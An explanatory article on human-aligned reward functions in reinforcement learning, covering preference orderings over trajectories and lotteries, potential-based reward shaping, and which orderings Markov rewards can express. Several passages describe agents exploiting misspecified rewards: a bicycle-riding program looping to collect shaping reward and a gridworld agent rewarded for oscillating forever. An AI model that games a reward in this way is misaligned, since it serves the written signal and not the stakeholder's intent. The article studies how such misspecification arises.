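# Human-aligned reward functions: matching a preference ordering over trajectories, and why that is hard

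## What it means for a reward function to respect a preference ordering

A human-aligned reward function is a rule for scoring behaviour that ranks possible courses of behaviour in the same order as the person whose wishes it should reflect. Reward functions belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by acting, receiving numerical rewards and adjusting its behaviour to collect more of them. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, list Go, chess, poker, StarCraft, data-centre cooling and the fine-tuning of language models among the field's successes. In each of these applications, someone must first decide which events earn reward, and how much. Better learning does not correct a mistake in that decision, because it only helps the program collect more of the reward as written.

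### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning describes a task as an interaction between an agent, the program that acts, and an environment, everything the agent acts on. At each step the agent chooses an action in the current state, and the environment moves to a new state, often partly by chance. In a board game, the state is the position on the board and an action is a legal move. A robot arm might observe a camera image and the positions and speeds of its joints, then choose an acceleration for each joint as its action.

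A policy is a rule for how the agent acts in each state. It may specify a single action or give probabilities over several. A trajectory is the complete sequence of states and actions from start to end.

The reward function gives a number to each step, and the sum of these numbers along a trajectory is its return. Most formulations also include a discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the successive rewards, the return of a trajectory τ is

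G(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 1 this is a plain sum. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so discounting favours reaching the reward sooner. At γ = 0 only the very next reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, and it can be read as assuming that the interaction stops with probability 1 − γ at each step. The states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, starting point, reward function and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process.

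Returns sometimes have a plain meaning. Knox's slides use a gridworld, a board on which the agent moves one cell at a time towards a goal. If every step before the goal earns −1 and there is no discounting, the return is minus the number of steps taken. In a game without draws, a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise makes the average return equal to the probability of winning.

### From numbers to a ranking

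A return of 10 means little until it is compared with the return of something else the agent could have done. A reward function ranks trajectory A at least as high as trajectory B when their returns satisfy G(A) ≥ G(B), provided that both begin in the same state. Otherwise, the difference in return could partly reflect the starting state rather than the agent's behaviour. The ranking depends on the discount factor γ as well as the reward function. If one trajectory earns 1 immediately and another earns 2 three steps later, the later reward is worth 1.46 with γ = 0.9, so the second trajectory ranks higher. With γ = 0.7, it is worth only 0.69, so the first ranks higher.

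In an uncertain environment, a policy produces a probability distribution over trajectories rather than a single trajectory. A driver's choices, for example, make a safe arrival more or less likely but can't guarantee it. Decision theorists call such a distribution a lottery, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) applies the term to reward specification. Reinforcement learning ranks lotteries by expected return, which is the sum of each trajectory's return multiplied by its probability.

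A small driving example from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, shows both rankings at work. A car can drive safely to its destination, stay parked, or crash, and the returns of these three trajectories are 10, 0 and −50. That is the order in which almost anybody would put them. Now take a lottery with a 90% chance of safe arrival and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected return is

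0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 9 − 5 = 4

Since 4 is more than 0, the reward function ranks this drive above staying parked. Muslimani and colleagues expect a human stakeholder to rank it below, which seems right, since few people would accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash for an ordinary trip.

To reverse the ranking, the crash's return c must make 9 + 0.1c negative, so c must be below −90. At exactly −90, the drive and the parked car tie. The lottery's ranking therefore depends on the value of c, even though all of these values put the three single trajectories in the right order.

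| Return of a crash | Order of the three single trajectories | Expected return of the 90/10 lottery | Crash risk at which driving and parking tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | correct | 8.9 | 90.9% |
| −50 | correct | 4 | 16.7% |
| −90 | correct | 0 | 10% |
| −1,000 | correct | −91 | 0.99% |
| −100,000 | correct | −9,991 | 0.01% |

Knox calls the risk in the last column the indifference point. Here it equals 10/(10 − c), so a designer who sets c to −50 has in effect decided that any drive with less than a one in six chance of a crash is better than staying at home, quite possibly without ever thinking about it in those terms.

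The figure of −90 depends on the other two returns. The lottery ranks below the parked car whenever the drop in return from parking to crashing is more than nine times the rise from parking to arriving. Leaving the crash at −50 and cutting the return of a safe arrival from 10 to 5 would therefore also put the lottery below the parked car. If the designer multiplies all three returns by 100, or adds 7 to each, every comparison between lotteries stays the same.

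The car also stays parked if nobody lets it drive itself. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) generalises this reference point to a baseline value, which is the expected return, by the designer's own preferences, when the designer deploys no agent. It classes performance below that baseline as detrimental. An agent that only falls short of the best possible performance may still be useful. Suppose the stakeholder's real attitude to risk corresponds to a crash return of −1,000. The 90/10 drive is then worth −91 to that person, against a baseline of 0. The reward function as written assigns the drive 4, so an agent that maximises it leaves the stakeholder worse off than having no agent.

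### Four strengths of agreement

The example shows the need to specify what the two rankings must agree on. Researchers have proposed several criteria, and their guarantees differ considerably.

The easiest to check refers to a finite set of comparisons. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, start from a data set in which a person has looked at pairs of trajectories and marked the better one in each. The label y is 1 if the person prefers the first trajectory of the pair and −1 if the person prefers the second. A reward function is human-aligned, on this definition, when every pair in the data set satisfies

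y × (G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)) > 0

In words, the trajectory that the person prefers must have the strictly higher return, with no exceptions. The strict inequality excludes a reward function that gives every trajectory the same return and so never contradicts anybody. But the definition can be no more demanding than the data. If the person has compared only the three single trajectories of the driving example, every row of the table above qualifies as human-aligned. If the person also compares the parked car with the 90/10 lottery, and the designer uses expected returns in the same inequality, the first three rows drop out. (The 2025 paper by Muslimani and colleagues does compare lotteries, and grades partial agreement with a score from −1 to 1, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.)

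A more ambitious standard is agreement on all trajectories, whether or not anyone has compared them. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) call a reward function human-aligned if it adheres to a given preference ordering over trajectories. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) treat such an ordering as one possible definition of a task, and allow it to be partial, so that some pairs remain unranked. An ordering can express details that a goal alone leaves out, for instance that the agent should reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or else settle for a nearer subgoal in under twenty.

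In Knox's slides, a "perfectly aligned" reward function orders all lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, as the human stakeholder does. The function with a crash return of −50 orders the three trajectories as the stakeholder does, but not all lotteries.

The remaining standard concerns only the top of the ranking. A reward function meets it if the policies with the highest expected return are the ones the stakeholder considers best. This standard is natural, since a reward function is usually meant to produce a good policy, but it is very easy to meet. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a recipe that works for any policy that names one action in each state, which is to give +1 when the agent takes the named action and −1 when it takes any other. The chosen policy then earns the maximum reward at every step, but every departure from it gets the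 same penalty, however bad it is. If the chosen policy brakes at a red light, creeping over the line and accelerating into the crossing traffic both earn −1 on that step.

In Knox's gridworld, a reward function can rank the slower routes in the wrong order. If a move towards the goal earns 0 and any other move earns −1, heading straight for the goal is still the best policy, just as it is when every step earns −1. By the usual convention, a move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it is, so an agent that bumps into the wall three times arrives three steps late with a return of −3. An agent that moves away from the goal twice arrives four steps late, because it must also undo each wrong move, but its return is −2. The slower route ranks higher, although the stated purpose was to reach the goal as fast as possible.

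Abel and colleagues make a similar complaint about defining a task by its best policy. In a small gridworld with a goal cell and a fire, that definition does not distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that never leaves its starting cell, because both are suboptimal.

### Which agreement implies which

Agreement on all lotteries is the strongest of these standards. A single trajectory is a lottery that gives that trajectory probability 1, so two rankings that agree on all lotteries also agree on all trajectories. They therefore agree on any finite set of trajectory pairs, as long as the person's labels correctly record strict preferences. In a given environment and from a given start, each policy produces one lottery, so the rankings also put all policies in the same order and agree on which are best.

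None of these implications can be reversed. A reward function that matches the preference ordering on some pairs may not match it on others, and one that agrees on which policies are best may still misorder the rest. Even matching the order of all policies in one environment would not guarantee a match on all lotteries. Muslimani and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that there are distributions over trajectories that no policy based on the current state alone can produce.

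If neither the environment nor the agent involves chance, two reward functions that rank trajectories alike have the same best policy. Each policy then leads from the starting state to exactly one trajectory, and the best policy is the one that leads to the highest-ranked trajectory. When outcomes are uncertain, reward functions that rank trajectories alike can have different best policies. Suppose the car has only two policies, driving and parking, and driving ends in a crash one time in ten. The only possible trajectories are the three in the example. A stakeholder whose own returns are 10, 0 and −1,000 ranks them in the same order as the written reward function does. But parking is the best policy by the stakeholder's returns, while driving is the best by the written ones.

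The reason is that an expected return is an average over outcomes, which depends on how far apart the outcomes are, and a list of trajectories from worst to best contains no distances. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) derived what many kinds of information about a reward function leave undetermined, assuming unlimited data. For most kinds, the remaining uncertainty doesn't prevent finding an optimal policy in one fixed environment. They identify error-free comparisons between trajectories as an exception, because these reveal only the order, which is insufficient in environments with chance. Preferences over lotteries, by contrast, determine the returns of the possible trajectories up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, the same freedom that let the designer in the driving example multiply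 by 100 or add 7.

There are two reasons to want a reward function to agree with the stakeholder on more than the best policies. First, Skalse and colleagues observe that practical learning algorithms often come with no guarantee of finding an optimal policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies. If an agent settles on its third-best policy, the stakeholder should also rank that policy high. Second, Muslimani and colleagues argue that when an agent learns while it works, its performance over its whole lifetime matters, including the long stretch before it finds a good policy. A change in the environment can also make the order of lower-ranked outcomes matter. For example, if a reward function gives a safe arrival 10, a crash −50 and a parked car −100, its best policy is fine on an open road. But when a blockage makes arrival impossible, crashing has a higher return than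 staying parked.

### Stating a problem and solving it

All these standards concern rankings that exist before any learning takes place. Once a designer has fixed the reward function, the discount factor and the starting conditions, each policy in the environment has an expected return, whether or not any algorithm ever finds that policy. As Knox writes of the ordering of policies, "Learning is not a consideration." A reward function defines a problem, and failing to solve a well-defined problem calls for different remedies than solving the wrong one. People who work on AI safety use the term outer alignment for whether the problem is the right one. Knox defines it as the alignment of the problem given to an optimiser, regardless of the solution.

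Abel and colleagues separate the two with a thought experiment about a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice must first decide what the task is and then find a signal that conveys it to Bob. Abel and colleagues also note that reward can define the task or leave a trail of "bread crumbs" that helps the agent learn, and that these two uses are easy to confuse.

The gridworld shows what can happen when the same rewards must both define the task and guide learning. A reward of −1 per step defines the task exactly but gives an untrained agent little guidance on where the goal is. A designer might add guidance by instead giving 1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. For an agent that starts three cells away, the direct route then returns 3. Stepping back one cell first returns 4, because the agent makes four moves towards the goal, even though this route takes five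 steps instead of three. Moving back and forth forever returns more than any route that reaches the goal, so an agent that learns to maximise this reward perfectly will learn the wrong behaviour.

### Whose ordering, and how consistent it must be

Every definition of a human-aligned reward function is relative to someone's preference ordering. That person, the stakeholder, is often not the one who writes the reward function. In real projects, as Muslimani and colleagues describe them, a domain expert knows what good performance looks like, and a reinforcement learning specialist has to translate the expert's wishes into numbers. These definitions don't require the stakeholder's preferences to be good. A reward function that matches a reckless passenger's preferences is aligned with that passenger, even if it puts other road users at risk.

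The definition also assumes that there is an ordering to match, even if nobody has written it down. Marklund and colleagues assume that a designer could in principle specify their own preferences, given enough time. Before doing so, the designer does not know which specification is right, a condition the researchers call specification uncertainty.

For comparisons between single trajectories, consistency mainly means that preferences do not run in circles. Lotteries require more. The classical conditions come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply them to distributions over an agent's histories:

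- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or considers them equally good. Indifference counts as a judgement; having no view does not.
- Transitivity: a person who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: a person who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a flip of the same coin between B and C, however the coin is weighted.
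- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Continuity guarantees an indifference point in the driving example. Someone who would refuse every drive with any chance of a crash, however small, violates continuity, and no finite crash return can represent their preferences. As the table shows, lowering the crash return reduces the tolerated risk but never brings it to zero. Completeness is also open to doubt, since people may have no settled view about some pairs.

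A person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if each trajectory can be assigned a number, called its utility, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A reward function ranks all lotteries as this person does when its returns equal these utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit. But the theorem assigns utilities to whole trajectories, while a return has to be built up one step at a time. Bowling and colleagues note that a designer can always define the reward for a step as the change in utility that the step brings about. However, this change may depend on everything that happened earlier, whereas the standard reward function in reinforcement learning depends only on the current step.

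## Which orderings a reward function can express: results since 1999

A Markov reward depends only on the current step. A person's preference between two trajectories may depend on how earlier and later steps fit together, so a Markov reward may not always be able to reproduce it. Most of the systematic work on which preferences Markov rewards can reproduce dates from 2019 onwards. An older question, which came out of practice, is how a designer can change a reward function that already gives the right ordering without altering that ordering.

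### Adding hints without changing the ordering

The usual reason for changing a reward function is to speed up learning. An agent that receives a reward only at the goal has nothing to learn from until it reaches the goal by chance. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. These added rewards can teach the wrong behavior. In a late-1990s experiment, a program learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress towards its goal, and it learned to ride in a loop that kept collecting this reward.

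Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the original reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state of higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much. To see why the ordering survives, add up the extra rewards along three steps, from s₀ to s₃, with the usual discounting:

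[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, as does γ²Φ(s₂), so every term between the first and last cancels. After N steps the sum is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and Φ bounded, γᴺΦ(s_N) goes to zero as N grows, so the return of every trajectory changes by −Φ(s₀). Trajectories from the same starting state all shift by the same amount, which preserves their order and the order of all lotteries over them.

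Muslimani and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for tasks that never end, potential-based shaping preserves a comparison between two lotteries for every potential if and only if both lotteries have the same distribution of starting states. Suppose a drive that begins in a garage has a return of 5, and another that begins on a motorway has a return of 3. With a potential of 10 for the garage and 0 for the motorway, the shaped returns are −5 and 3, so the order is reversed. This does not change the behaviour of an agent that cannot choose its starting point, but anyone who checks a shaped reward function against a person's rankings should compare only trajectories that start in the same state.

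Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change the best policy. In a never-ending task, the only changes that preserve the order of every lottery are multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding potential-based shaping. The proof is short. If two reward functions rank all lotteries from one starting state alike, their returns differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. After one function is rescaled, only the constant remains. Let D be the difference between the two rewards on a given step. From any state s onwards, the discounted sum of these differences must be the same whatever happens next, because otherwise two trajectories that share a path to s would shift by different amounts. If we write that sum as −Φ(s), then a step from s to s′ gives −Φ(s) = D − γΦ(s′), so D = γΦ(s′)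 − Φ(s), which is potential-based shaping.

A designer who cares only about the best policy can change the reward function in far more ways. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the changes that preserve optimal policies. Many of these changes reorder the policies that are not optimal.

### Where an episode ends

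Many tasks stop after finitely many steps, either because the agent reaches an end state or because time runs out. The term γᴺΦ(s_N) then no longer vanishes, and it depends on where the trajectory stopped. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two end states. Entering the first earns a reward of 0, and entering the second earns 100. Suppose the designer sets their potentials to 1,000 and 10, respectively, and the potential of the state just before them to 0. The shaped rewards for entering them are then 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the worse end state has the higher return whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, as nearly every discount factor used in practice does.

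Counting the potential as 0 in whatever state a trajectory stops fixes this. The shaping reward on the last step then cancels the accumulated potential, so every trajectory's return shifts by −Φ(s₀), as before. When a time limit ends the trajectory, the last state's potential also counts as 0, although that state can keep its ordinary potential in trajectories that pass through it. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step. That doesn't work, because it leaves a term from the second-to-last state, γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N−1).

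Adding a constant to every reward can also change the ordering when episodes differ in length. Adding 7 to every return preserves all comparisons, but without discounting, adding 7 to every reward raises the return of an N-step trajectory by 7N. This is sure to preserve the ordering only if all trajectories have the same length. In the driving example, a safe arrival has a return of 10 and a crash has a return of −50. Suppose the safe drive takes 70 steps, the crash comes after 5, and the designer subtracts 1 from every reward to discourage slow driving. The returns become −60 and −55, so crashing early now ranks above arriving safely.

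With discounting, adding a constant c to every reward raises the return of an N-step trajectory by c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ), which still depends on N. Every trajectory gains the same amount, c/(1 − γ), only in tasks that never end. In those tasks, adding a constant is the same as shaping with a potential that is equal in every state, but it can still affect learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of potential-based shaping depends on the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is and on the task's own rewards. Shifting the potential by a constant can make the shaping more effective.

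The gridworld from the previous section illustrates these changes together. An agent starts three cells from its goal, rewards are not discounted, and an episode stops at the goal or after 100 steps. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, so the shaping reward is +1 for a move towards the goal and −1 for a move away.

| Behaviour | −1 per step | +1 per step | +1 towards the goal, otherwise 0 | −1 per step plus potential-based shaping |
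|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal (3 steps) | −3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| One step back first (5 steps) | −5 | 5 | 4 | −2 |
| Back and forth, never arriving (100 steps) | −100 | 100 | 50 | −97 |

The second column of returns comes from adding 2 to every reward in the first, which completely reverses the ranking. Rewarding only moves towards the goal also reverses it, as the previous section showed. In the last column, every return is exactly 3 higher than under −1 per step, so the ranking is unchanged. The agent also still gets a hint on every move. Ng and colleagues gave methods for building potentials of this kind from distances and subgoals. Shaping is common, for instance in research on autonomous driving, but designers don't have to use the form that preserves the ranking.

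### An ordering that no Markov reward can match

All of this assumes that some reward function gives the right ordering, but for some orderings none does. For example, a car passes through two narrow stretches of road and can keep left (L) or right (R) in each. The stakeholder doesn't mind which side the car takes but dislikes it changing sides, so LL and RR both rank above LR and RL. The state records which stretch the car is in but not what it did earlier.

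Let a_L and a_R be the rewards for keeping left and right in the first stretch, and b_L and b_R those in the second. The returns are

G(LL) = a_L + γb_L and G(RR) = a_R + γb_R

G(LR) = a_L + γb_R and G(RL) = a_R + γb_L

The returns of LL and RR add up to a_L + a_R + γ(b_L + b_R), and so do the returns of LR and RL. LL and RR therefore can't each have a higher return than both LR and RL, because then their sum would be larger.

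Two comparisons are enough to produce the conflict. Ranking LL above LR requires b_L > b_R, because the two trajectories differ only in the second stretch, and ranking RR above RL requires b_R > b_L. Likewise, ranking LL above RL requires a_L > a_R, and ranking RR above LR requires a_R > a_L. No choice of rewards and discount factor gets more than two of the four comparisons right. Yet the stakeholder's preferences are coherent, and most drivers would share them.

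Abel and colleagues use the opposite case, in which the agent should take a different action in each of two states. They prove that no Markov reward can express it under any of three definitions of a task. The first is the partial ordering of trajectories described in the previous section. The second is a partial ordering of policies, which might rank a few excellent policies above a few terrible ones and leave the rest unranked. The third and simplest is a set of acceptable policies, which should all share the highest expected return, strictly above that of every other policy. For example, an agent on a grid might be told to keep moving in one direction, whichever direction that is. Four policies are acceptable, and no Markov reward makes only those four the best.

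Requiring acceptable policies to tie exactly is strict, so Abel and colleagues also consider a looser version, in which acceptable policies may differ in return as long as each beats every unacceptable one. This makes some additional tasks expressible. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and only the policy that takes the second action in both states is unacceptable. If the other three policies tied, the unacceptable one would have to tie with them, but giving more reward for the first action in each state puts all three above it. The two-state task with opposite actions remains inexpressible under the looser version, even if the designer can choose the discount factor or how the environment responds to actions.

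A reward function also cannot rank one policy above another if they differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, because the two always have the same expected return. A stakeholder who cares how a car would behave on a road it never takes cannot convey that preference through reward.

### Finding a suitable reward, or showing that there is none

For a finite environment that the designer knows completely, Abel and colleagues give algorithms that determine whether a reward function can express a given ordering. They run in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. The idea is easiest to see for trajectories. A return is a weighted sum of unknown rewards, where each weight is the discounted number of times the trajectory takes a given action in a given state. "The stakeholder prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2" becomes a linear inequality,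 and a whole ordering becomes a list of these inequalities.

Linear programming then looks for rewards that satisfy every inequality by the largest possible margin ε. Without the margin, a reward of 0 everywhere would satisfy every inequality as a tie. If the largest ε is above 0, the algorithm returns the rewards. Otherwise, it reports that no Markov reward exists. In the narrow road example, the inequalities include b_L − b_R ≥ ε and b_R − b_L ≥ ε (after absorbing the discount factor into ε). Adding them gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so ε can't be positive.

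For policies, the weights are expected discounted visits. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm compares the set only with its "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because a series of single-state improvements leads from any unacceptable policy to a best one, and it must pass through the fringe to enter the set. The method requires that rewards can take any value. If rewards are limited to a fixed, finite set of values, such as 0 and 1, the corresponding problem for policy orderings is NP-hard, so it has no efficient algorithm unless P = NP.

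The researchers also measured how often a task has no matching reward function. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward function. The share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. These environments are tiny and artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence about real tasks, but inexpressible orderings clearly occur outside hand-picked examples too.

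They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single reward function that suits both. A designer who is unsure which environment the agent will face may therefore have no correct reward function to choose, even if each possible environment has one. The algorithms can search for a shared reward function when the list of environments is finite.

### The reward hypothesis and its five conditions

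In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated the claim behind this work, which he called the reward hypothesis. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If so, reinforcement learning could in principle pursue any goal. Bowling and colleagues work out exactly what a person's preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold, but they neither confirm nor refute it.

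The four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions guarantee a utility for each history, and Bowling and colleagues add a fifth, temporal γ-indifference, so that Markov rewards can produce that utility. For any single step t and any two futures A and B, the condition requires the preference for "t, then A" over "t, then B" to be γ(t) times as strong as the preference for A over B, where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. In terms of lotteries, a person prefers A to B as strongly as C to D if a coin flip between A and D is just as good to them as one between B and C.

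Preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each step such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every history h, with a utility of 0 for the empty history. The present step can add to the value of the future or shrink it, but cannot rearrange it. The stakeholder on the narrow road breaks this rule. After L, the better future is L; after R, it is R. No multiplier between 0 and 1 turns a preference around.

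The discount in this theorem may vary from step to step, unlike the fixed γ of most reinforcement learning. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* similarly concludes that a reward alone may be insufficient even when preferences have the Markov property, and that the agent may need a second signal that multiplies later rewards. Bowling and colleagues also show how to recover the reward and the discount from a person's judgements. Indifference points give the utility of a step taken once and of the same step taken twice in a row. If these are 10 and 19, the reward is 10 and the discount is 0.9, because 19 = 10 + 0.9 × 10.

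| Condition | Preferences that it rules out | Does adding memory to the state help? |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Having no view about some pair, as people may when they weigh justice against mercy | No |
| Transitivity | Preferences that run in a circle | No |
| Independence | A cap on average risk, or a wish to raise the worst-off group's expected benefit | No |
| Continuity | Absolute priorities, such as refusing any crash risk for any gain in speed | No |
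| Temporal γ-indifference | Preferences about the future that depend on the past, as on the narrow road | Yes |

One objection is that real people violate the classical conditions, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in many experiments. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goal is distinct from their behaviour in pursuing it, and that the theorem concerns goals that a person can express rationally. This reply defends the theorem, but it is less useful to a designer who has only the stakeholder's actual judgements to work from.

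### Several objectives, attitudes to risk, and keeping options open

Independence is the condition that practical objectives most often break. Tasks are commonly specified as maximising one quantity while keeping another within a limit, and Bowling and colleagues show that such constrained objectives can violate both independence and continuity. For example, suppose a stakeholder wants to save as many minutes as possible on average, with a crash probability of at most 5%. A slow drive saves 5 minutes and never crashes. A fast drive saves 20 minutes but crashes 8% of the time, which breaks the limit, so the slow drive ranks higher. Now suppose a coin flip decides between driving and staying parked, which saves no time. With the slow drive, this saves 2.5 minutes on average with no risk. With the fast drive, it saves 10 minutes with a 4% risk, which is within the limit, so the fast option now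 ranks higher. This reversal violates independence, so no reward function can reproduce it.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examine multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. For each kind, they derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a scalar Markov reward to express a task, and they find that most tasks of all three kinds cannot be expressed by such a reward.

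An ordinary reward can express a preference over several objectives if the stakeholder is content with a fixed weighted sum of them. It can fail when the trade-off depends on the total for each objective. Suppose that a medical van can visit only one of two villages, and the stakeholder wants to maximize the lower of the two villages' chances of a visit. Tossing a coin is then better than always choosing either village. But the expected return of the coin toss is the average of the returns from the two fixed choices, so no reward function can rank the coin toss above both.

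A reward function can also express some attitudes to risk. A stakeholder who dreads crashes can lower the return of a crash, as the previous section showed. An objective that penalises variance in the total reward is harder to express. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of exactly 1. If the stakeholder subtracts more than 2 points per unit of variance, the second plan is better, but the agent can follow it only if the state records the first reward.

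One example of a modal task is never to enter a place from which the agent cannot return. In a single known environment, a designer can identify the traps and penalise entering them. But a reward function that depends only on states and actions can't express this task across environments, because the same state may be a trap in one environment and have a way out in another.

A natural response is to use more than one reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, which name one action in each state, some multidimensional Markov reward picks out exactly that set. A policy is acceptable if its expected return reaches a set minimum in every dimension. The narrow road needs two dimensions. The first gives +1 for keeping left in the first stretch and −1 for keeping left in the second, and the other reverses the signs.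 Without discounting, requiring both totals to be at least 0 admits LL and RR and excludes LR and RL. It also admits a car that tosses a fresh coin in each stretch to choose its side. That car changes sides half the time, but its expected totals are both 0. This suggests why the theorem covers only deterministic policies.

A utility with several components ranked by importance can express an absolute priority, because a lower-ranked component matters only when the higher ones tie. The mathematician Melvin Hausner obtained such utilities in 1953 by dropping the continuity condition. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) applies this idea to reinforcement learning.

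### Reward machines, temporal logic and other specifications

Designers can also use objectives other than Markov rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of writing an objective. For each ordered pair, they proved whether the first can express every ordering of policies that the second can, in every finite environment.

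A reward machine is a device with a finite number of internal states that runs alongside the task and tracks selected events. For the narrow road, it needs one state for the start, one for "kept left" and one for "kept right". It gives a reward of 1 if the second choice matches the first, which solves the problem. Reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can, and more.

Linear temporal logic describes a task with a formula built from words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", for instance "eventually arrive and never crash". It ranks policies by the probability that the formula is true. This suits strict safety rules. If a car has a constant chance of crashing at every step, however small, it will almost surely crash eventually, so its probability of never crashing is 0. Under discounted reward, a tiny change in a policy changes its value only slightly. But a formula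 is either true or false of a trajectory, so in an environment without chance it cannot rank arriving above staying parked and staying parked above crashing. Even the crudest reward function in the driving example produces that ranking.

Other specifications also have gaps. Ranking policies by their average reward over an unlimited future ignores anything that happens only early on. Applying a function to the expected return can express a threshold, such as wanting at least a 50% chance of arrival and not caring about any improvement beyond that. Scores for individual trajectories cannot do this, because if arriving scores higher, a higher chance of arriving is always better. Subramani and colleagues prove that each of five specifications can express an ordering that the other four cannot: reward machines, temporal logic, average reward, threshold-like functions of the expected return, and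 rewards with an added term for the agent's action probabilities.

The most expressive formalisms in the comparison nearly amount to listing the ranking of policies, and Subramani and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can optimise them in general. Some of their equivalence results also depend on generous assumptions, such as a separate reward function for every possible transition. So the results don't identify a replacement for Markov reward, but they do expose an assumption in much of the work on learning rewards from people. The learned model in that work assigns a number to each transition, so it can represent only Markov rewards.

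### Whether a single reward is enough

The argument about expressivity has a more public counterpart in the debate over whether a scalar reward is enough for general intelligence. In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. On this view, an agent that maximises a single number in a rich enough world has reason to develop perception, language, social skill and other useful abilities. Peter Vamplew and colleagues argued in response, in "Scalar reward is not enough" (2022), that developing artificial general intelligence and aligning it with people both require multi-objective rewards.

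The two sides are partly addressing different questions. One is whether maximising some reward would produce intelligence. That question is about capability, and a yes would not show that any reward expresses the ordering a particular stakeholder wants. On whether such a reward exists, the theorems support Vamplew and colleagues for some stakeholders and Silver and colleagues for others. Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If its owner's preferences meet the five conditions, one reward with suitable discounts captures that balance, however many considerations went into it. Someone who argues that no single reward can do so therefore needs to say which condition the owner's preferences violate.

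When an ordering violates temporal γ-indifference, defenders of scalar reward can reasonably propose adding memory to the state. If the state on the second narrow stretch records which side the car took on the first, a Markov reward function can give a higher reward when the sides match. In principle, this always works for trajectories of limited length, because the state can contain the entire history and the reward at each step can equal the resulting change in utility.

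Recording the full history requires a very large number of states. With four actions and 20 steps, there are about 1.1 trillion action sequences. Abel and colleagues cite this growth as a reason to doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning. A reward machine keeps the number of states small by recording only what matters, but someone has to know in advance what that is. The person who writes the reward may not learn that the stakeholder cares about changes of side until they see a car make one. The agent may also need access to the record. If an oncoming lorry sometimes forces the car to the right on the first stretch, the car can match its earlier side only if it has a record of which side that was.

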